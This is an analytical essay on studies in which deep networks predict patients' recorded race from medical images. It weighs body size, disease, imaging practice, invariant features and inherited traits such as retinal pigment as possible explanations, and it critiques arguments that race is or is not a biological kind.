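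The CT results are less certain because they come from far fewer people. The home test set included only about 60 patients from the screening trial, and the Stanford CT set includes only 23 Black patients. The Stanford interval (0.84 to 0.96) overlaps the home interval (0.93 to 0.98), so the apparent drop in accuracy there could be due to chance. The Atlanta interval (0.83 to 0.90) is entirely below the home interval, so the drop there is probably real. These figures are for whole scans. For single slices, the AUC was 0.92 at home, 0.80 in Atlanta and 0.83 at Stanford. Averaging the predictions over a patient's slices improves accuracy because some of the errors cancel out.

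In the abstract, the researchers report that high performance continued under external validation, with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for CT and 0.81 for mammography. This claim is loose, because the highest X-ray and CT figures come from internal tests and the team never tested the mammogram network at another hospital. The article also gives two AUCs for hand X-rays, 0.91 in the summary of experiments and 0.87 in the detailed results. The safer figure is 0.87, because the detailed results give an interval of 0.75 to 0.89, which excludes 0.91.

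The preprint includes an experiment that the journal version left out. The team trained a network on the Boston images to detect disease, with no race labels. They then replaced its final layer and trained only the new layer to predict race. The AUC was 0.86 for Black patients, 0.84 for White patients and 0.80 for Asian patients, while a network of the same design trained directly on race reached about 0.94. The disease network's features therefore encode race, whether or not the network uses that information to diagnose disease.

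The team did the same with a network trained to recognise individual patients, and it predicted race with AUCs of 0.83 to 0.90. This evidence is weaker because the preprint describes a random split for the patient-recognition task. If the team kept that split for the race test, images of the same patients were in both the training and test sets.

### Body size, disease and age as explanations

The team next looked for simpler explanations, in part by testing how well a characteristic from the patients' records, such as weight for height, predicted race without any image. The table compares these results with those of the image networks, using figures for Black patients where the researchers give several.

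| Information from the record | Collection | AUC from the record alone | AUC from the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body-mass index | Stanford | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Whether staff had recorded a body-mass index | Stanford | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Breast density | Atlanta mammograms | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Breast density and age | Atlanta mammograms | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| 14 labels for disease and devices | Boston | 0.61 | 0.98 |
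| 14 labels for disease and devices | Stanford | 0.57 | 0.98 |
| Age, sex, disease and build together | Atlanta | 0.65 | 0.99 |

The researchers included the second row in case staff recorded body-mass index more often for one racial group, which would have been a clue to race. For the combined test in the last row, they tried three kinds of statistical model, which had AUCs of 0.65, 0.64 and 0.64.

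The mammogram rows also show why researchers should check assumptions about a group against their own data. According to Emory's news article, breast density tends to be higher in African American women than in white women. But in the preprint's Emory training data, 41 per cent of images of Black patients are recorded in the two densest categories, compared with 51 per cent for White patients.

The researchers also compared patients who were alike in the characteristic to see whether a network still predicted race from the image. They divided the Boston patients into four bands of body-mass index, from underweight to obese, and trained and tested a separate network on each. The AUCs ranged from 0.89 to 0.98. The Atlanta network, tested within the same four bands, had AUCs of 0.92 to 0.99. Some of these groups are tiny, and the 0.98 for underweight Asian patients in Boston means very little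 because it comes from eight test cases.

For disease, the team trained a network on 35,307 Boston images labelled "no finding", which means that the radiologist's report mentioned none of the listed conditions. It tested the network on another 18,362 such images. The AUC was 0.91 for Asian, 0.95 for Black and 0.94 for White patients, almost the same as for patients in general. (The preprint gives the two sets of figures the other way round, but they are so close that it makes no difference.)

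The researchers used age to test whether the networks were detecting the accumulated effects of poverty, stress or poor care. If they were, the researchers reasoned, they should do better on older patients, who have had longer to accumulate those effects. Across five age bands in Boston, the AUC for Black patients stayed between 0.91 and 0.95, with no upward trend. The prediction is sensible, but the test is weak, because accuracy was already so high among the young that it had little room to rise, and the band up to age 20 contained only 43 test images of Black patients. The effects of living conditions also don't have to build up steadily over a lifetime, and some could be present by age ten.

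The journal version's summary of experiments includes one result that looks quite different from the rest, an AUC of 0.75 for a network trained on Boston data "with equal disease distribution". The summary refers readers to the online appendix for details. The article's text doesn't discuss the result, and the preprint has no such experiment. If balancing the diseases between racial groups really cut the AUC from about 0.94 to 0.75, disease would account for much of what the network had learned.

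That reading does not fit well with the "no finding" experiment. Patients with no recorded disease are already balanced for recorded disease, and the network did as well on them as on everyone else. A more likely explanation is that researchers usually balance a dataset by discarding images until the groups match. With 14 labels and only 1,935 Asian patients in the Boston collection, that could leave a small training set and a weaker network. This is a guess, because the article does not explain the 0.75. Until someone repeats the experiment with an unbalanced training set of the same size, the 0.75 is a reason to be less sure that disease plays no part.

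### Filtered, shrunken and masked images

The team also altered the images to find out where in them the information about race lay. How to interpret the results depends on whether the team retrained the network. When it trained a new network on the altered images, a high AUC shows only that those images still contain information about race. When it tested the original network on altered images, a fall in the AUC may only show that the network had not been trained on images like these.

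The team tested whether the networks rely on racial differences in bone density by retraining them on altered X-rays. Dense bone looks brighter, so the researchers capped every pixel at 60 per cent of maximum brightness, which turns the brightest areas into one tone. The AUC for Black patients was still 0.96 in Boston and 0.945 at Stanford, so the networks are unlikely to depend on how bright the densest bone is. But the bones' outlines against darker tissue remain, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not check how much bone was left in the images.

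The researchers also retrained the networks on filtered images. Any picture can be broken down into wave patterns, with broad waves carrying the large shapes and fine waves carrying edges and texture. A low-pass filter keeps only the broad waves, which blurs the picture. A high-pass filter keeps only the fine ones, which leaves something like a faint sketch or, in extreme cases, an apparently blank grey square. The networks did well on blurred images until the filter had removed nearly all detail, and on high-pass images that the radiologists on the team could not recognize as X-rays. When the researchers kept only waves within a limited range of sizes, the AUC for White patients was 0.86 for a range of broad waves and 0.75 for the finest range they tried, against about 0.91 for the full image. Both the large shapes and the fine texture therefore contain information about race.

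Shrinking the images produced a gradual decline:

| Image size in pixels | 512 × 512 | 160 × 160 | 80 × 80 | 32 × 32 | 16 × 16 | 4 × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC for Black patients | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

An image of four by four pixels shows no ribs or blood vessels, only a rough pattern of light and dark that depends on the patient's build and on the exposure and brightness settings. An AUC of 0.63 from such an image is modest, but it suggests that some of the signal is very coarse, and later researchers have examined pixel brightness for that reason.

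To test whether the information about race came from one part of the image, the team divided each X-ray into a grid of nine squares. Training with any one square blacked out barely changed the AUC for White patients, which stayed at 0.90 or 0.91. This is good evidence that no single marker, such as a technician's letters in one corner, explains the result. Training on one square alone gave AUCs of 0.87 or 0.88 for the top row, 0.81 or 0.82 for the middle row, and 0.75, 0.60 and 0.75 for the bottom row. Gichoya and colleagues describe performance as almost identical to that of the whole image "in most cases", but that description fits only the top row. The upper chest and shoulders evidently carry more information about race than the area around the diaphragm, a difference that gets little attention in the article.

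The remaining tests used the original Boston network without retraining. Software separated the lungs from the rest of each image. The AUC for Black patients was 0.74 on the lungs alone and 0.85 on the rest, compared with 0.94 on the full image. The researchers also produced saliency maps, which colour the parts of an image that most affected the network's prediction, and asked five radiologists to look for a pattern, but they found none. Covering the highlighted regions lowered the AUC to 0.79 for Black and White patients in the preprint's table, while the journal article gives 0.67 as the lowest value. On CT scans, the network did about equally well on slices from the top, middle and bottom of the chest.

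Adding random speckle or blur to the test images made the predictions much worse. The main text of both versions gives AUCs of 0.74 to 0.80 for speckled images and 0.64 to 0.72 for blurred ones. The preprint's table has lower figures, 0.64 to 0.72 and 0.59 to 0.64. Both sets of figures contradict Emory's news article, which says that fuzzy and low-resolution images did not significantly affect the predictions. Degraded images usually retained some information about race, and mildly degraded images retained most of it.

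### How much the tests rule out

The journal abstract states that race detection is "not due to proxies or imaging-related surrogate covariates for race". The preprint's abstract ruled out only "trivial proxies", a phrase the journal version keeps in its summary box. The discussion section makes the weakest claim and reflects the evidence best, allowing that a combination of features could be partly responsible.

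A rough calculation shows how much such a combination would have to contain. Suppose that a cue gives the patients of two groups scores that spread around two averages in bell curves of equal width. If *d* is the distance between the averages, measured in standard deviations, then

AUC = Φ(*d* / √2)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. An AUC of 0.65, the best result from the recorded characteristics, corresponds to a *d* of about 0.545. An AUC of 0.98 needs a *d* of about 2.90. When cues are independent of one another, the squares of their distances add up. Reaching 0.98 would therefore take (2.90 / 0.545)², or about 28, independent bundles of cues, each as informative as age, sex, disease and build together.

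The recorded characteristics, including body-mass index and the 14 disease labels, explain little of the networks' accuracy. Body build and disease themselves could explain more, because the records describe them crudely. The label for an enlarged heart is a yes or a no, while the X-ray shows the heart's size and shape. Two patients with the same body-mass index can carry their weight as muscle or as fat, around the shoulders or around the waist. A network trained on the images can use all of these details.

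Gichoya and colleagues write that all patients in the Boston and Stanford collections had their X-rays in the same locations and by the same processes, "presumably independently of race". The journal version added "presumably" to a claim that the preprint had stated as fact. Neither version presents data on this, and the journal article lists differences in imaging practice between racial groups among the possibilities to investigate. The portable machines in the Boston collection are a reason to doubt the claim, since staff may have judged Black and White patients too ill to stand at different rates.

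The journal version adds some tests of imaging practice. The team trained networks on images from a single type of equipment and from a single hospital site, for both chest X-rays and mammograms, and reports that accuracy held up, though the main text gives no figures. It also tested chest X-rays from CheXphoto, a set of digitised copies of Stanford images, where accuracy fell but stayed above chance. The equipment test is the most useful, since a network cannot use differences between types of scanner to predict race if all the images came from one type. But staff using the same type of scanner can still vary the exposure, the distance and the patient's position.

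Transfer between hospitals is the team's main argument against such explanations, but a habit common to all three hospitals would pass that test too.

### A weaker result from Michigan

An earlier attempt to predict race from chest X-rays was less successful. In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues at the University of Michigan studied 1,296 patients admitted to a large hospital with acute respiratory failure in 2017 and 2018. They were mainly interested in shortcuts, and wanted to know which patient characteristics a network could infer from an X-ray. Their networks identified sex with an AUC of 0.96, obesity with 0.91 and pacemakers with 0.97. For race, which they coded as Black or not Black, the AUC was only 0.66, with an interval of 0.54 to 0.79.

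They suspected that even this modest result was indirect. The Black patients in the group differed in age from the others, so age alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.61, and networks can estimate age from an X-ray. The interval for the race network includes 0.61, so the network may have detected nothing about race beyond its link with age. By coincidence, the Emory team also got an AUC of about 0.66 from patients' records without any image.

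Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge the conflict. Jabbour and colleagues had first trained their network on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert and then adjusted it on their own patients, and the Emory team suggests that mismatched labels between the collections may have lowered its accuracy. This explanation isn't very persuasive, because the same starting point gave excellent results for sex and obesity, so the mismatch would have had to harm race prediction in particular. The Emory preprint also contains evidence against it, since a new final layer could predict race with an AUC of 0.86 from the features of a network trained on Boston disease labels.

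A simpler explanation is the small number of Black patients, who made up only 9 per cent of the Michigan group. After Jabbour and colleagues set aside patients for validation and testing, about 75 Black patients remained for training, whereas the Boston network had more than 5,000. The test set had only about 23, which explains the wide interval. A small training set can be enough, since the hand X-ray network reached 0.87 with fewer than 500 images. But about half of those were of Black children, so it had about three times as many examples of the smaller group as the Michigan network.

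The Michigan patients were also unusually alike, since they all had the same kind of acute illness and were X-rayed at about the time it began. If part of the racial signal in the larger collections comes from differences in why people needed a scan, this group would contain less of it. Retraining the Boston network on a random sample with only 75 Black patients would help separate this explanation from the effect of having fewer patients. If its AUC also fell to about 0.66, the number of patients would be enough to explain the gap.

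## What accuracy at a new hospital shows about the features

The chest X-ray networks that Gichoya and colleagues trained at one hospital lost only a little accuracy at the other two. Good accuracy at a new hospital is not enough to show that the networks rely on a feature that is the same everywhere, as machine-learning researchers precisely define it. Even a feature that met that definition could have a social rather than a biological origin.

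### Invariant features

A feature is invariant if its relation to the label stays the same in every environment. An environment is any set of conditions under which people collected the data, such as a hospital, a country or a decade. For any two environments *e* and *e*′, and any value *h* of the feature:

P(label | feature = *h*) in *e* = P(label | feature = *h*) in *e*′

If 80 per cent of patients with a certain collarbone shape are labelled "Black" at one hospital, 80 per cent of patients with that shape must have the same label at every other hospital.

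*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) brought the idea into machine learning in this form. Its example is a network that learns to tell cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so the network learns to call green landscapes cows, and it fails on a cow standing on a beach. Suppose that 80 per cent of the cow pictures from one country show pasture, and 90 per cent of those from another. The link between cows and green is strong in both countries, but its strength differs, which suggests that the background is not part of what makes something a cow. The method looks for features for which the same final classifier is best in every environment (here, each country). In practice, it adds a penalty to the training loss, which grows whenever adjusting the final classifier would improve the results in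 one of the environments.

A second example from the same paper shows how easily an unstable relation can look stable. One quantity causes an outcome, which causes a third quantity. The same rule predicts the outcome from its cause in every environment. Predicting the outcome from its effect means multiplying the effect by *v* / (*v* + ½), where *v* is a variance that differs between environments. In the two training environments *v* is 10 and 20, so the multipliers are 0.95 and 0.98, and a researcher with data from those two might well call the relation stable. But in an environment where *v* is 0.5, the multiplier is 0.5.

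*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* proves that the method's practical version can miss the intended invariances even on very simple problems, and can then do worse in new environments than ordinary training. *Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features* (2022) adds a step to filter out "spurious invariant features", which are stable across the training environments but are not the ones the researchers want. Gichoya and colleagues trained ordinary networks on one hospital at a time, so nothing in the training favoured invariant features.

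Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, state a related requirement for individual cases. A network *f* is counterfactually invariant to some factor if changing only that factor would leave its prediction the same:

*f*(X(*z*)) = *f*(X(*z*′))

Here X(*z*) is the image as it would have been if the factor had the value *z*. For an X-ray, the factor might be the type of machine. The network is invariant to machine type if the same woman, X-rayed at the same moment on a different machine, would get the same score. Nobody has both images, so nobody can check this directly.

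Researchers can instead check the network's scores, but the right check depends on what causes what. If the label helps to cause the image, a network that is invariant to the machine should give people with the same label the same spread of scores on every machine. If the image causes the label, and the machine and the label have a hidden cause in common, the spread across all patients should be the same on every machine. Veitch and colleagues show that these two conditions are generally incompatible, so a researcher who picks the wrong one may throw away useful information without achieving invariance. Hospitals record a patient's race without looking at the X-ray, so the first condition fits better here, although shared ancestry can influence both the label and the image. A network must meet this condition to be counterfactually invariant, but meeting it doesn't prove that the network is.

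A stable AUC is a weaker finding than either kind of invariance. Suppose that a cue appears in 70 per cent of Black patients' X-rays and 40 per cent of other patients' X-rays at every hospital. Its AUC is 0.65 everywhere. But according to the preprint *Reading Race*, Black patients make up 6 per cent of the Stanford collection, 19 per cent of the Boston one and 44 per cent of the Atlanta one. A patient with the cue therefore has a 10 per cent chance of being Black at Stanford, 29 per cent in Boston and 58 per cent in Atlanta. The cue would meet the definition of an invariant feature above only if researchers first reweighted the patients so that each group had the same share at every hospital. Veitch and colleagues avoid the problem by considering only environments in which each label is equally common.

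The AUC can also stay the same while the cues behind it change. If one cue predicts race only in Boston and another predicts it equally well but only at Stanford, a network that adds the two will have the same AUC in both places, even though neither cue is invariant.

### From "it transfers" to "race is biological"

The argument that people draw from the networks' success, often without spelling it out, has five steps:

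1. The classifier is accurate at hospitals that supplied none of its training images.
2. So its features do not depend on the hospital.
3. So they lie in patients' bodies and not in local practice.
4. So they are inherited.
5. So race is a biological kind.

Gichoya and colleagues accept roughly the first two steps. They write that the networks' success in different places suggests that the networks "do not rely on local idiosyncratic differences" in imaging, but they define race as a social construct throughout. The essay in Quillette comes closest to accepting the later steps.

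There is good evidence that race classifiers transfer to new hospitals for chest X-rays, but this does not hold for every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* tested networks on heart ultrasound videos. Their predictions of age and sex transferred between institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate to begin with and did not transfer well. The researchers concluded that the networks had inferred race from confounders. Race information in networks trained to diagnose disease may also be fragile. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, race prediction from such a network had an AUC of only 0.623 on Stanford images after training on Boston images. Blacking out everything except the lungs reduced this to 0.566 but made little difference on the Boston images.

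Accuracy at a new hospital rules out quirks of the training hospital as the explanation, but not habits that all the hospitals share. A network that recognises cows by the pasture around them would also transfer well from a country where 80 per cent of cow pictures show pasture to one where 90 per cent do. Boston, Stanford and Atlanta all have large American teaching hospitals, whose staff learn from similar textbooks and buy scanners from the same few manufacturers. Race is also linked to their patients' housing, insurance and work in broadly similar ways. The preprint *Reading Race* allows that a "constellation" of subtle signals, such as scanner settings and technicians' preferences, could explain the results, but argues that these factors alone are not enough. That may be right, but accuracy at a new hospital is evidence against this explanation only if the signals differ between hospitals.

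### Twenty weak cues

An example shows how accurately social patterns alone could predict race. Suppose that twenty features of an X-ray, such as a scar from an untreated infection, a sign of heavy work, or a particular exposure setting, each appear in 70 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of another. Suppose also that the features are independent within each group, so having one doesn't change a patient's chance of having another.

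If a cue appears in 70 per cent of patients in one group and 40 per cent in the other, we can find its AUC by comparing random pairs of patients, one from each group. Only the patient from the first group has the cue in 0.7 × 0.6 = 42 per cent of pairs. Both or neither have it in (0.7 × 0.4) + (0.3 × 0.6) = 46 per cent, and these ties count as half. The AUC is therefore 0.42 + 0.23 = 0.65.

Now let the network simply count the cues. Patients in the first group have 14 on average and those in the second have 8, a gap of 6. The variance of the count is 20 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 4.2 in the first group and 20 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 4.8 in the second. The difference between two random patients' counts therefore has a variance of 9 and a standard deviation of 3. The gap is two standard deviations wide, and Φ(2) gives an AUC of about 0.98. (The estimate of 28 independent bundles for the 2022 study was higher because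 it assumed graded cues. A yes-or-no cue produces many ties, so it has to separate the groups more clearly to reach the same AUC of 0.65.)

At a new hospital, the result depends on how common the cues are there:

| Social pattern at the new hospital | Cue present in first group | Cue present in second group | Average gap | AUC of the same network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 70% | 40% | 6 | 0.98 |
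| Half as strong | 62.5% | 47.5% | 3 | 0.83 |
| Absent | 55% | 55% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Reversed | 40% | 70% | −6 | 0.02 |

The network transfers perfectly to any hospital with the same pattern. If researchers tested it at fifty such hospitals and adjusted for the size of each group, every cue would satisfy the definition of an invariant feature across those hospitals. The cues would still be useless where the pattern is absent. Arjovsky and colleagues distinguish the environments that supply the training data from the set of all possible environments, and their definition requires a feature to be invariant across the full set.

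Real cues are rarely independent. A man who does heavy work is more likely to live in poor housing and to have gone without treatment, so the second and third cues partly repeat the first. If every pair of cues has a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the standard deviation of the difference rises from 3 to about 5.1 and the AUC falls to 0.88. Adding more cues of the same strength cannot raise the AUC above about 0.92 at that correlation. At a correlation of 0.3, the AUC for the original set of cues is 0.78. Social cues could therefore explain the 2022 results on their own only if they were nearly independent or at least a few of them were strong.

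The same limit applies to inherited traits. Tall people tend to have long ribs, so height and rib length provide overlapping evidence. Like Edwards's calculation with genetic markers, the example describes what happens when a classifier adds up weak evidence, and the result is the same whether the evidence comes from genes or from working conditions.

### Bodies, inheritance and kinds

Accuracy at a new hospital does not by itself show that the features lie in the body, because hospitals may share imaging practices. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) reports the share of chest X-rays taken from front to back, the usual way with patients who cannot stand. It was 75.9 per cent for White patients, 72.1 per cent for Asian, 68.9 per cent for Black and 66.1 per cent for Hispanic patients. If those shares reflect who tends to arrive very ill or who gets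 a bed, other American hospitals may well have similar ones, and the direction of the X-ray would then be a cue to race there too. But the cue is very weak, because it separates Black from White patients with an AUC of only about 0.535. It would take more than 300 independent cues of that size to reach 0.98.

A feature that varies by hospital can still come from patients' bodies, because hospitals admit different kinds of patients.

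**The features are inherited.** Even if a network responds to something in the chest, and does so throughout the United States, the patient may have been born with that feature or acquired it. In the generative-AI study, one model associated race with features that higher average bone density in Black people might explain. The study did not conclude that the cause was biological, since environment, nutrition or some unmeasured structural artefact could produce the same association. A feature caused by a national pattern of diet would transfer between hospitals as reliably as one caused by a gene. Showing that the features are inherited requires other evidence, such as DNA or a comparison of people who share ancestry but have lived differently.

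Whether inherited features would make race a biological kind depends on what "biological kind" means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Race*, the criteria that historically defined the concept of race include a biological foundation that passes from one generation to the next, and discrete groups in which all members, and nobody else, share certain biological characteristics. A high AUC is not evidence of such groups. In the twenty-cue example, the AUC is 0.98 even though each cue is absent in 30 per cent of the first group and present in 40 per cent of the second.

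On a more modest definition of race, such as Hardimon's or Spencer's, inherited features that follow continental ancestry would fit the claim that race is biologically real. But they would add little support for it, because defenders of those definitions can already cite the genetic clusters.

A network's success at several hospitals fits equally well with the view in Tolbert's *Restricted Racial Realism* (2025). Tolbert holds that a scientific category is real to the extent that it is stable, meaning that its relation to outcomes stays the same across contexts. This is close to the definition of an invariant feature. Racial categories are stable in some settings but not in others. For example, race predicts wealth in the United States, but the relationship does not carry over to other countries without an account of their history. Tolbert concludes that race is real only within limited domains.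 Three American hospitals would all lie inside one such domain.

The Quillette essay does not go through these steps. For its claim about average differences between racial categories, it cites a page of Charles Murray's book *Human Diversity* and examples such as the sickle-cell trait and responses to drugs. Such differences exist, and a network could use them, but that doesn't show that this network found an inherited signal. The essay's reasoning supports only a hypothesis about the X-rays, not the conclusion that race is a biological kind.

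### The mirror argument

Many people on the other side argue, no more convincingly, that because race is a social construct, a network that predicts it must be relying on artefacts.

A social label can correlate with inherited traits. Surnames are set by law and custom, but where sons take their father's name, men who share a rare surname are more likely to share a Y chromosome, which also passes from father to son. A laboratory could therefore guess some men's surnames from their DNA, even though surnames are a social convention. American racial categories also depend on custom and law, and they closely match estimated continental ancestry for most people. If ancestry influences any feature visible in a chest X-ray, a network could use that feature to predict the social category.

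Another flaw in the argument is that a feature with a social cause isn't necessarily an artefact. Lung damage from years of breathing polluted air has social causes, but it is real, and a doctor would want to know about it.

Soon after the preprint appeared, a Stanford dermatologist wrote on Twitter, in a post quoted by Quillette, that the study shows that "none of the biological attributes are predictive of race." The team had tested only a few recorded characteristics, such as body-mass index and breast density, and found them weak predictors. It plainly did not think it had ruled out biological mechanisms, since *Reading Race* suggests extending the work to ultrasound and magnetic resonance imaging, which may help to isolate "any underlying biological mechanisms" that carry racial information into images.

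Taylor's *London Review of Books* piece, also called *Reading Race*, comes close to making the same mistake. Taylor found it almost unbelievable that an algorithm could detect "even a hint of a socially defined construct" in an X-ray reduced to four pixels by four. This is less surprising if the construct influences who gets X-rayed, how ill they are by then, or which machine staff use, since any of these can change the image's overall brightness.

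A recent paper, *RadDiff*, also makes the reverse argument. *RadDiff* trained a network on 15,000 chest X-rays, split equally among White, Asian and Black patients, and the network chose the right category about 75 per cent of the time. The X-rays that the network had classified as White or Asian with more than 95 per cent confidence were then compared using the paper's own tool, which combines several language and vision models to describe how two sets of images differ. The descriptions of the White set mentioned large hernias and the position of catheters and breathing tubes. Seven of the ten main descriptions of the Asian set emphasised that the lungs looked normal. The paper concludes that race prediction in medical imaging is "largely driven by non-biological confounders".

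The experiment can't support such a broad claim. The comparison left out Black patients, and a network that is wrong a quarter of the time may not use the same cues as the much more accurate networks of 2022. The tool describes images in the vocabulary of radiology, so it would miss a feature that radiologists have no word for. Even among differences that radiologists can name, it ranked the right answer first only 47 per cent of the time in the team's own benchmark, and 23 per cent in the hardest cases. The network also may not have used the differences the tool found to separate the two sets of images. The researchers write that they aimed to find potential confounding factors, not to assert biological differences, and several of their findings, such as hernias and overinflated lungs, are conditions of the body.

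Some of the dispute is about whether race prediction is a fault. Quillette quotes a blog post by Oakden-Rayner, one of the 2022 study's authors, which said that "the model has learned something wrong". According to the post, team members who worked on clinical care and safety were horrified by the results, while some of the computer scientists did not understand why. Quillette mistakenly objects that calling the features wrong makes sense only to someone who believes that race has no biological correlates. A network that diagnoses pneumonia partly by the shape of the collarbone is using something that is not a sign of pneumonia, whether the shape comes from genes or from carrying loads. Oakden-Rayner's worry applies wherever the features come from, provided that diagnostic networks use them, which race prediction alone does not establish.

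### Predicting a label and identifying race

The Next Web's *No, MIT's new AI can't determine a person's race from medical images* (2022) rejects both readings. It argues that a network learns to guess the labels that people assigned, and that people can assign labels to anything. The writer imagines being the only person who can see aliens inside some of the lemons on a tree, and pointing to those lemons. A network might learn to predict where the writer will point without learning anything about aliens.

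The objection is right that the networks estimate the race recorded in a hospital's file, and nothing in the method makes that record a fact about the patient's nature. But the article's claim that researchers can train a network to predict anything with enough tuning is too strong. If the writer chose lemons on a whim, a network could memorise the lemons in its training set, but on a new tree it would be guessing, with an AUC of 0.5. It could do better only if the writer favoured some visible kind of lemon, perhaps the large ones. Success on new patients at a new hospital therefore shows that race labels are linked to something in the images, which the lemon analogy does not explain.

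*To which reference class do you belong?* (2024), a study of race and brain scans, asks the remaining question, "What exactly are we predicting?", and whether it might be skin colour. It also notes that researchers usually study racial differences using self-reported race, not genetic ancestry. A network trained on such labels could be predicting ancestry, skin colour, social position or how clerks record race, and its AUC would not show which.

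Philosophers face the same problem in the social sciences. According to *Measurement, Race, and Anti-Realism* (2026), accounts of race as real implicitly reason that race must be real because social scientists measure racial populations successfully. The paper's abstract does not discuss medical images, but someone who takes the networks' accuracy as proof that race is a fact about the body reasons in much the same way. The networks' predictions agree with the race recorded on hospital forms, but researchers trained the networks to match those forms, so the agreement is weaker support than two independent measurements would provide.

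### Tests that could tell the explanations apart

A test can distinguish the rival explanations only if they predict different results. Testing a network at a fourth American teaching hospital would help little, because every explanation predicts that it will work there. The table sets out four better tests. Each column assumes that the whole signal comes from one source, though in practice several probably contribute.

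| Test | If inherited traits carry the signal | If illness and living conditions do | If imaging practice does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run an American network in a country with a different social pattern | Scores follow ancestry | Scores follow local hardship and disease | Scores follow local imaging habits |
| Image everyone in the same way | AUC holds | AUC holds | AUC falls |
| Compare people with the same recorded race but different ancestry | Scores follow ancestry | Scores are alike when living conditions are alike | Scores are alike when clinics are alike |
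| Compare African Americans with recent African immigrants | Both groups score as Black | Immigrants score lower | Scores depend on the clinic |

The first test needs a country where ancestry, race labels and living conditions are related differently. Were and colleagues cite studies of ancestry and colour in two north-eastern Brazilian cities with contrasting ethnic compositions, and of ancestry and skin pigmentation in Cuba. Researchers there could compare a network's scores with DNA, colour and income separately. Using only the local race label would be a mistake, because a fall in the AUC might mean only that the same word covers different people. Zou told Stanford HAI that who counts as a member of a race depends on the country and the century.

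Accuracy could also fall because the new hospital uses scanners the network was not trained on. The heart ultrasound study suggests checking for this by having networks predict age and sex from the same images. If those predictions stay accurate at the new hospital and race prediction does not, the new scanners cannot have made the images unusable in general, though they could still have removed a cue that only the race network used.

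For the second test, a hospital would have to use the same machine, patient position, exposure and file processing for every patient, and assign patients to technicians at random. Gichoya and colleagues ran a partial version of this test with one type of equipment. If the AUC fell sharply under a uniform protocol, imaging practice would explain much of the signal. If the AUC stayed about the same, the signal would have to come from patients' bodies or from which patients the hospital sees, and the test would not show whether any bodily differences were inherited.

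Existing collections allow an easier approximation. Many Boston patients have X-rays from both portable and fixed machines, so researchers could compare a network's race scores for the same person on each. These X-rays come close to the pair of images that Veitch and colleagues' definition requires. The match is imperfect because a patient who needed a portable machine on Monday but was able to stand on Friday has also recovered somewhat.

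The third test uses cases where label and ancestry differ, such as the few Black participants in All of Us with at least half European ancestry. If a network's score for "Black" rose steadily with the share of African ancestry among patients who all call themselves Black, inherited traits would be a natural explanation. But people with more African ancestry tend to have darker skin, and others may treat them worse for it, which could also explain the trend. So could differences between hospitals, since both hospitals and ancestry vary by region. Comparing siblings would be cleaner, because children of parents with mixed ancestry inherit slightly different shares by chance but grow up in the same home. Those differences are small, so the study would need a great many siblings with both DNA and scans.

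Tolbert observes that African and Caribbean immigrants in the United States have better cardiovascular health than African Americans, although official forms classify them all as "Black". This suggests comparing the networks' scores for recent immigrants and African Americans. If the networks detect the effects of growing up Black in America, they should give a woman who arrived from Ghana last year a lower score for "Black" than they give African Americans. If they detect African ancestry, her score should be at least as high, because she probably has more of it. She may be unusually healthy even for Ghana, since healthy and educated people are more likely to emigrate, so researchers would have to match immigrants and African Americans on illness before comparing their scores.

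## Inherited physical traits as the explanation

The networks could be detecting inherited anatomy even if races are not biological kinds. Genes influence many features that scans record, and some of those features differ on average between populations from different parts of the world. Recorded race matches estimated continental ancestry for most American patients, and a network can combine many faint cues. Inherited traits also don't depend on the hospital, so a network that relied on them would work at other hospitals, and it would do about as well on patients with no recorded disease as on everyone else, which is what Gichoya and colleagues found with chest X-rays.

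Other explanations can predict the same results, so the case for inherited physical traits needs evidence about particular traits. That evidence is much better for eye photographs than for chest X-rays.

### Pigment at the back of the eye

A fundus photograph is a colour picture of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The background behind the blood vessels is darker in eyes with more melanin. *Machine learning derived retinal pigment score from ophthalmic imaging* (Rajesh, Olvera-Barrios and colleagues, 2025) reduces the colour of that background to a single number. The software removed the blood vessels and the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, from each photograph and averaged the colour of the rest, ignoring brightness. The researchers scored 44,320 participants in UK Biobank, a British health study that also holds their DNA.

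They searched the DNA of 37,067 participants of European ancestry for variants associated with a higher score and found them at 20 places in the genome. Earlier research had linked 17 of these places to hair, skin or eye colour. They could check 17 of the 20 in a second English study, and all 17 had an effect in the same direction. *iGWAS*, a separate search for genes linked to retinal colour, found 34 regions, 13 of which were already linked to hair, eye or skin colour.

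Genes that explain differences within a group need not explain the gap between groups. If a gardener plants half a sack of mixed seed in good soil and half in poor soil, genes explain much of the variation within each plot, but the soil explains the gap between the plots. For retinal pigment, there is a more direct link between genes and the gap between groups. Each copy of one variant in the gene *SLC45A2* was associated with a pigment score about half a standard deviation higher. The variant made up only 2 per cent of copies of the gene in the European sample, but most people in West Africa and East Asia carry it. If it has the same effect there, someone with two copies would score about one standard deviation higher than someone with none.

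Black participants scored 1.15 standard deviations higher than white participants, and Chinese participants scored 1.49 higher than white participants. If the scores had the same spread in both groups, a gap of 1.15 would give an AUC of about 0.79, and about one white participant in eight would score above the Black average. The gap between typical members of the groups is probably larger, because the researchers adjusted for self-described skin and hair colour.

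Every ethnic group had members in every fifth of the scale, except that no Chinese participants were in the lightest fifth. The researchers conclude from this overlap that nobody could determine ethnicity from the score alone. Nobody could do so with certainty, but a score can still be strong evidence. Among UK Biobank participants, 92 per cent of whom were white, half scored between −9.9 and 10.4. In a set of photographs from Tanzania, half the scores were between 36.4 and 44.9. Different cameras may account for part of that gap.

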